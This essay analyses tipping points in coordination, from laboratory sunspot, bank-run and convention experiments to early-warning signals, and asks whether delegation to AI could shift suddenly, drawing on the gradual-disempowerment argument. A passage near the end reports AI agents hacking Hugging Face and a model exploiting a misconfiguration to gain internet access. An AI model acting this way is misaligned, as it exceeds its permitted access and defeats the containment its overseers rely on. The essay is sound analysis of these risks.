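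Duffy and Fisher relate this to how quickly information flows. A trader who can see others' bids has a better guide to their behaviour than an arbitrary signal. They also found that the traders needed a shared understanding of the signal's wording.

Fehr, Heinemann and Llorente-Saguer (2017), in *The Power of Sunspots*, varied the signals in a coordination game. Groups came to follow a salient public signal, but adding private signals weakened its influence. Some groups followed private signals that were highly correlated with one another, although following them was not an equilibrium. So people may coordinate on irrelevant events somewhat more readily than the theory predicts.

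These experiments support the central claim behind expectation-driven switching, that a signal can move a group without changing anyone's payoffs. But participants saw such signals repeatedly and could learn how others responded, so the results leave open whether a single speech could dislodge a convention that has lasted for decades.

### A threshold in the payoffs

If people have no such signal, they may coordinate on the payoffs themselves. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), in *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, had participants choose between a safe payoff and a risky one, which they received only if enough others also chose it. The higher the risky payoff, the fewer people had to choose it for it to be paid. Participants made ten of these choices in each round, with different risky payoffs. In some sessions everyone knew these payoffs exactly, and in others each person saw them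 with a private error.

Whether their information was exact or private, participants mostly chose the risky option above some threshold and the safe one below it. The point at which they coordinated was about equally predictable in both conditions, even though the game with exact information has several equilibria over a range of payoffs. An earlier version of the study, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2001), asked whether these multiple equilibria might make public information destabilising. Thresholds were closer to the global-game solution with private information, and exact information shifted them towards the equilibrium that pays everyone more. Changes in the payoffs moved the thresholds in the direction that the theory predicts.

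Arifovic and colleagues object that showing people ten situations side by side may encourage them to use a threshold. But they report that John Duffy and Jack Ochs found thresholds too when they changed the payoff from round to round instead.

This is evidence that people switch at a threshold in fundamentals, even where the theory allows several outcomes. It does not test Frankel and Pauzner's argument, which depends on people being locked into their choices while fundamentals fluctuate. Each choice here lasted for one round, so there was no settled state whose recovery could be measured.

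### Runs on a sound bank

Arifovic and colleagues kept the payoffs constant for longer, ten rounds at a time. In each of eight groups in Canada and China, ten participants had one experimental dollar each in a bank and decided whether to withdraw it early or wait. Each received 2 dollars if everyone waited and 1 dollar if everyone withdrew. The researchers changed the interest promised to early withdrawers, which changed the share of depositors who had to wait for waiting to pay more than withdrawing. They used seven values of this share between 10% and 90%. The required share rose over the session in four groups and fell in the other four.

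When waiting required 50% of depositors or fewer, all eight groups ended up waiting. When it required 80% or more, all eight ended in a run. At 70%, the results varied.

- Three groups started with seven or eight people waiting, and ended with two or none.
- Three started in a run and stayed there.
- One started with six people waiting and rose to eight.
- One went from six to eight and back to six.

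If participants had chosen whichever option currently paid more, a group with eight people waiting should have moved towards ten, because waiting paid about 1.73 and withdrawing 1.54. But one group went from eight down to two. Groups with six people waiting should have fallen into a run, but one rose to eight. The published article (2013) describes persistent path dependence in this middle range and switches between the two equilibria while fundamentals were fixed.

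Fixed fundamentals rule out bifurcation and rate-induced tipping, but either noise or expectations could still be the cause. The researchers' explanation resembles models of mistakes in coordination games. They assume that participants respond to the previous round and sometimes try the other option, and they estimate from the data how often participants experiment in this way.

By their estimates, if the number of people waiting had been one short of the requirement, a participant who knew that withdrawing had just paid more would still wait about 56% of the time. If the number had been one above the requirement, a participant who had waited would switch to withdrawing only about 4% of the time. A standard model, which assumes participants are equally likely to experiment with switching in either direction, puts the boundary between waiting and running at a requirement of 50%. The observed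 boundary lay between 50% and 80%, which the unequal rates would help to explain.

What the model treats as random experimentation may partly be forward-looking behaviour. Arifovic and colleagues suggest that people kept waiting because they hoped the group would coordinate better in the next round, which is a forecast about other people. The analysis uses only choices, which alone can't show whether people were experimenting at random or acting on such a forecast.

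Uncertainty about payoffs also seems to matter. In Garratt and Keister's *Bank runs as coordination failures* (2009), runs were rare when participants knew how many depositors would need their money early, but frequent when this number was random.

The groups in Arifovic and colleagues' experiment settled almost at once when the requirement was very low or very high, but often took several rounds at 50%, 70% and 80%. This settling time is perhaps the closest these experiments come to measuring recovery, but it is the time a group takes to settle after the payoffs change, rather than the time a settled group takes to recover from a disturbance. Also, no stable state was about to disappear, because waiting and running were both equilibria at every requirement.

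### Committed minorities

An established convention can also change because some people refuse to follow it. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people online and placed them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, randomly paired participants saw a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Each group soon agreed on a name, and the researchers then introduced confederates who always used a different one.

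In five groups, confederates made up less than 25% of the population. A few participants adopted the new name but eventually went back to the old one, and by the final round an average of only 6% of the ordinary participants were using it. In the other five groups, confederates made up between 25% and 31%, and a majority adopted the new name every time. In one pair of groups, a single additional confederate was enough to change the outcome.

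Centola and colleagues explain the result with a model in which people choose the name that would have served them best in their recent interactions. A simplified version shows that this is a fold. Suppose each participant remembers her last 12 partners, uses the name that more of them used, and tosses a coin if there is a tie. Let p be the share of all choices that go to the new name, G(p) the probability that it wins this count, and C the share of confederates. At a steady state,

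p = C + (1 − C) · G(p).

If C is small, this equation has a solution at which almost nobody except the confederates uses the new name, and a higher one that acts as a threshold. By my calculation for this illustration,

 the two solutions merge and vanish at C ≈ 24.2%. The full simulations by Centola and colleagues put the tipping point for large populations at 24.3%.

This experiment therefore supports bifurcation tipping. Once the minority is large enough, the old convention stops being a stable state, and people who respond only to the past abandon it. The model, which assumes no foresight, predicted 80% of participants' choices correctly. Centola and colleagues stress that the 25% figure is not universal. In the model, for example, a smaller minority is enough when people remember fewer than five interactions.

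They report no recovery rates, but the simplified model predicts where recovery should slow. At the low steady state, one more use of the new name leads to less than 0.1 further uses when C is 15%, 0.37 when it is 21%, and 1 at the fold. Most of the slowing in recovery should therefore appear between 21% and 24%. To detect it, researchers would probably need dozens of groups in that range, as in the yeast experiment.

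Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2021), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, designed a large laboratory experiment to test a threshold model of social tipping. Preferences within a society changed gradually while pressure to conform held the old norm in place. This makes it a closer analogue of a slow approach to a fold than Centola and colleagues' experiment, in which the pressure on the old convention arrived all at once. In their VoxEU summary, *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, Andreoni and colleagues explain that they used a laboratory because one cannot tell from historical cases of sudden change which model could have predicted them, and because it is hard to know from outside whether a norm still reflects what people want.

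A gradual design like this one would be well suited to measuring recovery before the switch, but nobody appears to have measured it in any of these experiments.

### Slowing before market crashes

Diks, Hommes and Wang (2018), in *Critical slowing down as an early warning signal for financial crises?*, looked for slowing in financial records instead. They examined daily stock indices before the crash of October 1987, the Asian crisis of 1997, the dot-com crash of 2000 and the financial crisis of 2008, and added a measure of credit risk and one of expected volatility for 2008. They found statistical evidence of slowing before the 1987 crash, but the results for the other three crises were mixed or insignificant.

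Even the positive result is fragile. The records covered either 200 trading days with 100-day moving windows or 500 trading days with 250-day windows, so each contained only two non-overlapping windows. Guttal and colleagues studied the same crash with different settings and found no strong trend in autocorrelation.

It is tempting to conclude that expectations caused the three later crises, but a missing signal is weak evidence for this. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions*, explain that indicators of slowing assume small disturbances around an equilibrium, an assumption that fails for noise-induced and rate-induced tipping as well. A fold can also go unnoticed if the record is short or the slowing comes late. Suppose that 90% of expectation-driven switches and 60% of folds would leave no detectable signal in records of this length. Then a missing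 signal would make an expectation-driven switch only one and a half times as likely relative to a fold as it was before. (These percentages are invented for the example.)

Warning signs of a crash are also hard to find in prices. A price that follows a random walk does not tend to return to any particular level, so its autocorrelation is close to 1 whether or not a crash is near. And because prices reflect expectations, they can jump as soon as expectations change.

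A signal that does appear is not conclusive either, because interacting variables can produce one in a stable system, as *Illusions of Criticality* showed. A small example makes this concrete. Let x and y be two variables that recover at rates of 1 and 2 per year, with independent noise of equal strength acting on each, and let y push x but not the other way round:

dx/dt = −x + ky, dy/dt = −2y, plus noise.

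If k rises from 0 to 5, the variance of x grows about fivefold and its yearly autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.56. The recovery rates stay at 1 and 2, and no value of k makes the system unstable. At k = 5, a disturbance of size 1 in y lifts x to 1.25 before both die away. An economy in which media attention increasingly affects investment might produce such a record without being near a tipping point.

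*Illusions of Criticality* supports its argument with recordings of brain activity during epileptic seizures. It also shows that systems with more than one variable pass through a phase of temporary amplification before a true bifurcation. Observers may therefore think a system is closer to tipping than it is.

### Detection methods from 2026

Two works from 2026 try to improve on autocorrelation and variance. *Koopman early warning signals for bifurcation and rate-induced tipping* represents a complicated system through many functions of its state, chosen so that they evolve linearly. The indicator is a residual, which measures how badly a limited set of these functions reproduces the data. For rate-induced tipping, the analyst adds the history of outside conditions. The residual should then grow when the stable state moves in ways that the fitted functions do not capture.

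The paper's tests of the method include population models, an oscillator, models of the Atlantic overturning circulation, and records of bacteria, vocal cords and a power blackout. In the rate-induced cases, autocorrelation or variance often rose whether or not a run later tipped, which qualifies Ritchie and Sieber's finding that these indicators can give some forewarning. The new residual rose much more in runs that tipped, and the paper reports that this residual classified runs better than the older indicators did. However, only two of the ten runs in the most realistic ocean simulations tipped, so these simulations offer little evidence on how often the method would fail.

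The analyst has to choose between the bifurcation and rate-induced versions of the method beforehand. Each test then covers one type of tipping and checks whether the residual separates runs that tip from runs that do not. Success does not show that the method can identify the mechanism behind an unfamiliar record. The paper also notes that the residual can grow for reasons other than a moving stable state.

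Sevinchan, Roesch and colleagues (2026), in *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems*, trained a neural network called TipPFN on about a million simulated prediction tasks. Each simulation contained one of three types of bifurcation, embedded in a larger random network of interacting variables. TipPFN learns to estimate how far a system is from its bifurcation. When analysing a new record, it can use up to three example records from the same system without further training.

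Sevinchan and colleagues tested TipPFN on 12 families of models and 9 observed systems, including seizures, ocean circulation, a power blackout and bacteria. They report that it detected tipping earlier and more accurately than classical indicators and other machine-learning methods, even in some rate-induced cases, which were absent from the training data. They measured accuracy as the probability that a record that tips gets a higher score than one that does not. This probability doesn't depend on how common tipping is, so a method can score well and still produce mostly false alarms when tipping is rare.

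None of the test systems the two papers name contains actors who forecast one another's choices. The blackout record comes closest, since people run power grids, but it covers the grid and not anyone's expectations.

The training target would also be misleading for such actors. In the shared model with identical costs, forward-looking organisations can already leave the state of no delegation at z = 0.524, but a perfect estimate there would put the group only about halfway from z = 0 to the point where that state disappears.

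### Measurements that would discriminate

Measuring recovery, expectations and choices directly would give more informative evidence. The figures below are illustrations from the shared model with different costs at z = 0.548, where 10% of organisations delegate.

The first measurement is recovery after a known shock. Suppose an outage forces some organisations to take tasks back, and the share that delegates falls from 10% to 5%. If organisations respond only to the present, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points remains after a year. If they look ahead and expect recovery, the gap is about 2.6 points. Close to the fold, almost the whole gap would remain. The speed of recovery therefore shows whether a fold is near, without relying on the random fluctuations used to estimate autocorrelation. It is less useful for detecting foresight, because a difference of 0.6 points is easy to miss.

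Larger shocks would be more informative because they could carry the share past the threshold for present-minded organisations. If the share then returns while payoffs stay the same, current payoffs cannot explain the direction it moved. The bank-run group that collapsed after starting with eight people waiting is a laboratory example. It also shows the limits of the test, since a few random choices could have caused the same collapse in a group of ten.

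Surveys can show whether expectations changed before behaviour did. If organisations come to expect a general move to delegation, their forecast of the share a year ahead jumps from 10% to about 42% while the current share is still 10%. Surveys have to be frequent to catch this jump, and they can't predict it, only show the order of events afterwards.

The order matters because people may base their expectations on the past. Hommes (2018), in *Behavioral & experimental macroeconomics and policy analysis*, reviews experiments in which participants forecast prices or other economic quantities that depend on everyone's forecasts. When higher forecasts lead to higher outcomes, groups often settle on forecasts that follow the trend. Such forecasts amplify a change that has already started. Like the straight-line pollution forecasts in Müller and colleagues' model, they would not justify a separate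 class of tipping.

In *Are Sunspots Learnable?*, participants forecast total employment in an economy with three steady states, so the data include their expectations. Researchers could use this design to help tell the mechanisms apart by disturbing the economy, timing its recovery, and checking whether forecasts or employment moved first.

Researchers could also ask organisations what they would do if nobody else delegated, if half did, and if almost everyone did. The answers would give a rough estimate of complementarity, as in the TikTok experiment. Unless complementarity is strong, neither a fold nor an expectation-driven switch is possible in the shared model.

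Another measurement is how many organisations change their choice at the same time. The total share of organisations that delegate responds slowly, so it is better to watch the decisions made at each review. Among 1,000 organisations, about 83 come up for review in a month, and normally about 8 of those choose to delegate. In the first month of an expectation-driven move, that number rises to about 30, although the total share increases by only about two percentage points. During a slow approach to a fold, the number would rise gradually over years.

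But many organisations would also switch together if AI suddenly became much cheaper. For present-minded organisations, a rise in z of 0.26 would have the same effect on the first month's choices. Simultaneous switching is therefore evidence of a common cause, which could equally be a change in payoffs or in expectations.

To separate these two, researchers need an announcement that leaves payoffs unchanged. In the laboratory they can use a random signal. Elsewhere, most announcements also contain news that changes payoffs, such as a government's promise of support. Researchers could instead study prominent publications of figures that were already available. If organisations begin to switch after such a publication and say they now expect others to switch, changed expectations are the likely cause. But some organisations may have missed the figures the first time, so researchers would have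 to find out beforehand who already knew them.

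## Where a sudden shift in delegation to AI would fall

An organisation delegates a decision to AI when it acts on the system's output and no person has worked out or checked the answer. *Societal delegation* is the share of decisions in companies, governments and private life that people delegate this way. It is narrower than AI use, since a clerk who asks a chatbot for a draft and then rewrites it uses AI but delegates little.

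Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that growing delegation to AI could lead people to lose their influence over society, in a way that could be effectively irreversible, even if AI improves in small steps and no AI system seeks power. In their account, economies and states serve people fairly well partly because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers. As AI takes over the work, this dependence weakens, and votes and purchases have less influence. Companies that keep strict human oversight lose ground to competitors that give it up.

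The argument does not establish whether delegation would ever shift suddenly. Kulveit and colleagues list tipping points among the questions for future research, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms that their scenario and a related one rely on.

Nobody appears to have measured a tipping point in delegation to AI, or a slowing of recovery before one. Researchers have built models that tip, and have collected evidence on some of the conditions a sudden shift would need.

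### Models of growing reliance

In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, Huang and Vishnoi (2026) model a person who does many similar tasks and hands some of them to AI. The person's skill grows with practice and decays without it. The share of tasks handed over rises whenever the AI does better than the person. In the long run, the person either keeps full skill and delegates nothing, or delegates everything and loses the skill. If the share of delegated tasks were fixed, there would be only one long-run outcome. With a more capable AI, more starting points lead to the loss of skill.

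The equations also show what recovery would look like. Write a for the AI's skill, on a scale from 0 to 1, and k for the speed at which habits change. Near the high-skill state, a lapse into delegation fades at the rate

κ = k(1 − a)².

With the paper's default of k = 3, this is 0.75 at a = 0.5 and 0.12 at a = 0.8, in the model's units of time. It reaches zero as a approaches 1, where the high-skill state meets the boundary between the two outcomes. Slowing therefore starts much earlier than it does before a fold. But lost skill returns slowly in any case. With uninterrupted practice, a shortfall of 10% takes about 11 time units to halve, and the next halving takes about 21, however weak the AI is. Someone who watched skill instead of delegation would see slow recovery all the time. (These figures are illustrations worked out from the paper's equations, which Huang and Vishnoi describe as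 qualitative and not calibrated.)

The two outcomes in this model arise within a single person. If people lose their skills at different times, delegation across the whole population can rise smoothly even though each person tips.

In the population simulated in *The enrichment paradox* (2026), human capability stays above 0.80 when AI capability is below 0.80, but drops to 0.16 when AI capability is 0.90 and to about 0.05 when it is 0.95. Either a fold or a continuous change could produce such a curve. In the shared model, the share still changes very steeply when costs differ slightly too much for a fold.

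*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates agents who solve a task alone, accept an AI answer, or check it. Seeing others accept answers unchecked makes agents more willing to do the same. A simplified version of the model has two stable states only if the strength of this social pressure, multiplied by how decisively agents choose, exceeds 4. This is the shared model's condition β > 4s in different symbols.

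At the strongest pressure Biswas simulated, the product is 6, so the condition holds. But two states exist only while the advantage of checking lies between about 0.26 and 0.34, on a scale where a correct answer is worth 1. The full simulation showed no *hysteresis*, meaning the population did not stay in a new state after conditions returned to their earlier values. Biswas attributes this to differences between agents, chance events in a finite population, and changes in the advantage of checking. Social pressure still did harm, raising an index of overreliance from about 0.3 to about 0.5 when agents could see one another's unchecked use.

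### Whether rivals' choices matter

A second equilibrium requires strong complementarity, and the most direct evidence on this comes from experiments that tell firms what their rivals are doing. In *Innovation without borders?*, Baumann, Cullen and colleagues surveyed 3,316 firms in twelve euro-area countries in late 2025 and asked each what share of similar firms had invested in AI. On average, firms underestimated the domestic share by 14 percentage points. The researchers then gave a random half of the firms the true figures.

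The informed firms planned to put 10.1% of their investment over the next year into AI, compared with 8.3% for the others. A firm raised the AI share of its own planned investment by 0.57 percentage points for each additional percentage point of domestic rivals it expected to invest in AI. Beliefs about foreign rivals had no significant effect.

This is good evidence that beliefs about other firms affect plans, but it overstates β if firms also learn from their rivals that AI works, because that lesson changes their estimate of z. Baumann and colleagues try to separate the two effects and find stronger responses in less concentrated markets, which they regard as suggestive evidence that competition plays a part.

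We also can't tell from the figure of 0.57 whether there are two equilibria. That would require each additional firm that adopts AI to lead more than one other firm to adopt it, at least over some range. The experiment relates a share of firms to a share of an investment budget, so a value below 1 does not rule this out. The model behind the experiment assumes a single equilibrium.

A similar experiment found a smaller effect for AI. In *The Innovation Race*, Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025) told about half of roughly 3,000 Italian firms about their competitors' use of robots and AI. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *What Sparks Tech Adoption?*, 44.3% of informed firms planned to adopt robots by 2027, compared with 37.6% of the rest, but plans to adopt AI barely changed. About half of the firms already intended to adopt AI, and firms' guesses about their competitors were more accurate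 for AI than for robots, so there was less for the information to correct. The two results may be compatible if news about rivals affects how much firms spend on AI more than whether they use it.

Firms don't always carry out their plans, so it is useful to have a study that followed them for longer. Menkhoff, in *Belief Updating and AI Adoption*, gave German firms information about AI's productivity gains and about adoption in their industry. A year later, adoption was more likely in firms where the survey respondent had a lot of authority over decisions. Firms that already used AI cut their prices when they learned about competitors' adoption. Such cuts are one way adoption by some firms could put pressure on the rest, as the shared model assumes.

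Within organisations the evidence is weaker. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) examines a rollout at Microsoft, where engineers had up to 54% higher odds of trying a coding agent if at least a quarter of the colleagues who reviewed their code already used it. If 10% would otherwise have tried it, 54% higher odds would mean that about 15% did. But engineers who review one another's code probably also do similar work, which could explain part of the difference. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) reports on a field experiment that assigned access to generative AI at random. In the teams with the most access, an average of only 37% of close coworkers had it, which may have been too few for an effect on teams to show.

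People can also misjudge the share they are reacting to. Students in *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) estimated on average that 65% of their peers regularly used AI for schoolwork, which was too high. Firms in the European experiment guessed too low. Publishing accurate figures might therefore speed up adoption among firms and slow it among students.

### What organisations expect

Forward-looking behaviour is easier to document than complementarity. In the U.S. Census Bureau's survey of US businesses, 17% to 20% of firms used AI between December 2025 and May 2026, and 20% to 23% expected to use it within six months (*Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026).

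Firms' forecasts of their own AI use have become more accurate. *AI Expectations and Outcomes* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) finds that adoption was at first slower than firms expected, then briefly faster, and has recently been close to expectations. TechInformed gives the underlying figures. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25% within six months, but it grew by 14%. In late 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to use AI, and about 21% reported using it two quarters later.

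The Economic Innovation Group notes that expected use began to climb in August 2024, while actual use stayed on its earlier trend until the beginning of 2025. An expectation-driven switch would unfold in this order, but so would ordinary purchasing, because a firm that plans to buy software reports the plan before the purchase even if it ignores its competitors. The Census question covers a firm's own plans, not what it expects others to do. The gap of about three percentage points between expected and actual use is also no evidence that firms foresee a general move to AI.

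Executives do mention rivals in surveys, though companies that sell AI products or advice conduct many of these surveys. Cisco's *How CEOs see AI in 2026* (2026) found that 65% of 2,500 chief executives feared missing opportunities by investing too little, up from 53% the year before, according to UC Today's *CEOs Bullish on AI But Fear They’re Falling Behind, Cisco Research Finds*. In a survey by the consultancy BCG (2026), 94% said they would keep investing at least as much even if AI did not pay off within a year. Yet in a survey for the software company Dataiku, 65% of chief executives now worried more about committing to AI vendors too early (Tech Observer, 2026).

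Many firms are evidently investing ahead of results. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found that over 80% of firms reported no effect of AI on either employment or productivity in the past three years, but that on average they forecast a productivity gain of 1.4% over the next three. They may expect AI to improve, or they may expect their rivals to adopt it. Only the second expectation can fulfil itself through other firms' choices. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to ask executives whether they would still invest if they knew that their rivals would not.

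### How quickly choices change

Organisations can revise some choices about AI in an afternoon, while others bind them for years. A company can order its whole staff to use a tool from Monday, but a public agency with a five-year contract may have to wait for it to expire.

The shared model shows how much this matters. If organisations with identical costs review their choice four times a year and all of them start to delegate, half have switched after about two months. If they review it every five years on average, this takes three and a half years. With small shocks, slow revision also means that a switch starts at a higher z and is harder to undo. (The figures are again illustrations.)

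However, a single value of δ cannot describe a real organisation. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, find that AI spreads through US firms from the top down and the bottom up. Workers sometimes use it where the firm has not adopted it, and firms sometimes adopt it without their workers using it. Workers can change their habits from day to day, while contracts, software and job descriptions change more slowly.

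Large employers also weaken the assumption that no organisation can move x alone. TechInformed explains how estimates of adoption can differ between 18% of firms and 78% when weighted by employment. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of all firms but provide only about 27% of jobs, and large employers adopt earlier. A few decisions by large employers can therefore change many workers' tools at once. In economy-wide data, that would look like a sudden shift even if no firm had responded to any other.

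### Skills and oversight that lag

In the safeguard model, people's skills and their capacity to oversee AI protect the low state if they grow along with AI's capabilities. Huang and Vishnoi cite studies of writing, programming and mathematics that suggest unaided skill can decline instead. AI assistance immediately improved performance, but people retained less, transferred less to new problems, or did worse on later tests without AI. The effects varied between users, and a lower test score after a course or an experiment is far from the loss of a profession's expertise.

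If skills do erode, the erosion acts as a delayed form of complementarity. Organisations that delegate train fewer people, which makes it harder for others to find staff who can do the work. Suppose this adds η to the complementarity β once the supply of skills has adjusted. With a cost spread of s = 0.26, the shared model has no fold at β = 1, because a fold requires β above 1.04. An η of 0.1 raises the total to 1.1, which creates a fold. An experiment lasting a few months would measure only β, and anyone relying on it would wrongly conclude that a fold was impossible.

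Expectations can start this process early, through what Kulveit and colleagues call *anticipatory disinvestment*. Firms and workers who expect AI to take over a task stop investing in the skill, and the resulting shortage makes the takeover more likely. A trainee accountant who switches careers today affects the supply of accountants for decades, but that decision would not appear in current figures on AI use.

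Oversight may also lag simply because AI works too fast and on too large a scale for people to follow closely, as Kulveit and colleagues expect. This is a forecast, but OpenAI has already said that its precautions needed time to catch up. In August 2026, it announced that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. It had paused one kind of training for two weeks while it secured its research systems and extended its monitoring.

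How much a pause achieves depends on how fast safeguards adjust. If a safeguard adjusts on a timescale of one month (ε = 12 per year), a two-week pause closes about 37% of the gap. At ε = 0.5 per year, the value in the earlier example, it closes only 2%. Such a pause can help a company repair its monitoring, but it gives a workforce almost no time to learn new skills.

### Incidents and pauses as common signals

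The incidents and pauses of 2026 show how a public event might move many organisations at the same time. OpenAI's August announcement came after its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. In September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most powerful models after one of them exploited a misconfiguration and gained limited internet access. UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access* reports that the company resumed training and internal use on 1 October with additional safeguards. OpenAI also notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

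Unlike a sunspot, this news affects payoffs. An organisation that learns of such an incident has reason to think delegating is riskier, whatever other organisations do, so its estimate of z in the shared model falls. A drop in delegation after an incident would therefore not by itself show that organisations were reacting to one another.

OpenAI paused without waiting for its rivals, and a PYMNTS headline contrasted its decision with Meta's push in the opposite direction, so the news did not lead all developers to make the same choice. The incident at Hugging Face happened only in July, so the Census figures from August onwards may show whether the news affected the companies that buy AI. If firms' plans to use AI fell before their actual use did, that would suggest the news had changed their expectations, but not whether those expectations were about AI's safety or about other firms.

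### Growth without a second equilibrium

All this evidence is also compatible with delegation growing smoothly because AI improves and organisations differ in how useful they find it. If complementarity is weak, each value of z has only one steady state, and x rises along an S-shaped curve. x can rise quickly in the middle of the curve without any threshold, and it would fall again if z fell.

If z rises at a constant speed and others' choices do not matter, the *log odds* of use on the logistic curve, ln(x/(1 − x)), also rise at a constant speed, so we can compare records that start at different levels. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (Federal Reserve, 2026) covers individuals. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) extends the Census measure for firms to July 2026. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic,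 June 2026) gives figures for Anthropic's own code.

| Measure | Period | Change | Rise in log odds per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults using generative AI outside work | August 2024 to November 2025 | 36% to 50% | 0.46 |
| US workers using it at work | August 2024 to November 2025 | 33% to 41% | 0.28 |
| US firms using AI | November 2025 to July 2026 | about 18% to 22% | 0.38 |
| Anthropic's merged code written by its model Claude | February 2025 to May 2026 | low single digits to over 80% | about 4 |

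The last column was calculated for this comparison, with "low single digits" taken as 3%. If adoption by firms continued at its recent rate, half of them would use AI about three and a half years after July 2026. Anthropic's code changed roughly ten times as fast, but that doesn't prove tipping, because a smooth curve with a steeper slope would pass through the same two values.

The figures for individuals are the best evidence for smooth growth. In the shared model with logistic costs, any fold where the low state vanishes lies below 50%, and the share then jumps well above 50% and can't settle near it. Use outside work has reached 50% without any reported jump, which counts against a fold in that measure, at least if people's costs resemble a single logistic curve.

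At 22%, it is too early to apply this test to firms, because the growth so far fits many values of β. With a cost spread of s = 0.26, a rise from 18% to 22% would need z to increase by about 0.025 if β is 1 and by about 0.065 if β is 0. Nobody measures z on this scale, so we can't tell the two cases apart.

How firms use AI also fits a gradual process. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of business use of ChatGPT, concludes that adoption is only the beginning of deployment, because firms still have to learn where AI belongs in their work. In the euro-area survey, only 9% of firms reported significant use, while 32% used AI very rarely. Bonney and colleagues find that 66% of firms use AI to support people in their tasks and that only 2% have reduced employment.

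But the smooth-growth account is weak in one respect. It rests on data about use, and the kind of delegation that worries Kulveit and colleagues may follow a different path. The Census counts a firm as a user from the day an employee first asks a chatbot a question, so its figure does not change when the firm later lets AI systems approve invoices without review.

Averages can also hide abrupt changes. Suppose an economy consists of fifty industries of equal size, and each jumps from 10% to 90% delegation, on dates spread evenly over the next ten years. The national share would rise by a steady 8 percentage points a year, and the jumps would show up only in data for single industries.

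Sudden changes in the data can be just as misleading. In November 2025 the Census Bureau changed its question from AI use in "producing goods or services" to use in "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). In early 2025 about 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and by the end of June actual use was in line with these plans. By the end of the year, under the new wording, about 18% used it. Joining the two series would therefore show an abrupt doubling that comes at least partly from the change in wording.

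Smooth growth in delegation would not refute the concern about disempowerment either, because Kulveit and colleagues expect trouble from a high level of delegation, however society gets there. A smooth path would leave more time to respond, and small reductions in the appeal of delegating would slightly reduce delegation, rather than having no effect until a threshold is crossed.

### Individual use

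Delegation by individuals will most likely grow smoothly. By one measure, use has reached 50% without a jump, and much of what people get from a chatbot does not depend on whether their neighbours use it. Some people may lose skills and become dependent, as in Huang and Vishnoi's model, but they would do so at different times.

The main reason to doubt this is that people may copy one another's checking habits. If everyone in a team accepts AI answers without checking them, a colleague who verifies each one looks slow. In a close-knit team whose members have similar views, unchecked use could then reach a fold even though overall AI use grows smoothly. The association at Microsoft is consistent with this, but it concerns whether people try a tool, not whether they check its output.

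Recovery should slow before such a fold, because habits of this kind mostly respond to what colleagues do now. A single team would be too small and its record too noisy to show this, but a large company has thousands of teams, which could serve as replicates like the populations in the yeast experiment. Slower recovery in national figures would be weak evidence of a fold, since it also occurs midway through smooth growth.

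Measuring the share of AI answers that people verify, and how well they do the same work without AI, would be more informative than counting users. Biswas suggests making verification visible to others, which reversed the spread of unchecked use in the simulations. If this remedy also worked in real teams, social pressure would be part of the cause.

### Competing firms

Firms meet several of the conditions for a sudden shift. They respond to what they expect domestic rivals to do, plan ahead, and commit themselves for a while. Their delegation to AI has grown gradually so far, and may well continue to. If it did jump, the most likely cause would be that AI's price and quality had crossed a threshold that depends partly on expectations. AI prices and performance change often and in public, much like the fluctuating fundamentals in Frankel and Pauzner's theorem. Firms' forecasts have also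 become accurate, which would be surprising if several very different futures were equally believable.

An expectation-driven switch remains the most serious rival explanation. The theorem requires that AI could also become so expensive or unreliable that a firm would take its tasks back even if all others kept delegating. Many executives might find that hard to imagine, and if they rule it out, the theorem no longer applies. A general move to delegation could then begin at a lower z simply because firms expected it. The theorem also assumes that firms are identical, but real firms differ.

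Recovery rates would probably give little warning under either explanation, because forward-looking firms would move before the fold, while disturbances still fade fairly quickly. The switch would be more predictable if a threshold in fundamentals caused it, since similar industries should then switch at similar levels of price and performance. If expectations caused it, those levels could vary widely, and the switch would follow some event that firms had noticed together.

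Firms in the European experiment responded to domestic rivals but not to foreign ones, so a switch would probably happen in a single country or industry first. Analysts should look at decisions within narrow groups of competitors and ask those firms what they expect one another to do. A drop in spending on training junior staff may be an even earlier sign, because firms that expect to delegate a task to AI can stop training people for it years ahead.

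### Public agencies

The classification of public agencies is inferred from the model, not from records of their AI use. Agencies have no competitors that could put them out of business, and their choices tend to last. Complementarity could still arise if other agencies and companies sent an agency more AI-written applications, appeals and contracts than its staff could read. Kulveit and colleagues add that states compete with one another and that laws drafted by AI might become too complex for people to follow without AI.

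If an agency tips, the most likely cause is that such demands grow faster than its rules, skills and review staff can adapt, which would be rate-induced tipping. For example, an agency might start by letting AI sort applications during a backlog, then let it decide the simple ones. By the time the agency has new rules and trained reviewers, it may have lost the people who could do the work without AI.

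Slow procurement gives some protection against this. In the safeguard example, a sudden rise of 0.4 in z tipped the share to 91% when organisations reviewed their choices once a year. If they review them every five years and the safeguard adjusts at the same speed as before, the share peaks at about 10% and falls back. The outcome of a one-off rise depends on how fast organisations revise their choices relative to how fast the safeguard adjusts, so the share would still tip if the safeguard also became five times slower.

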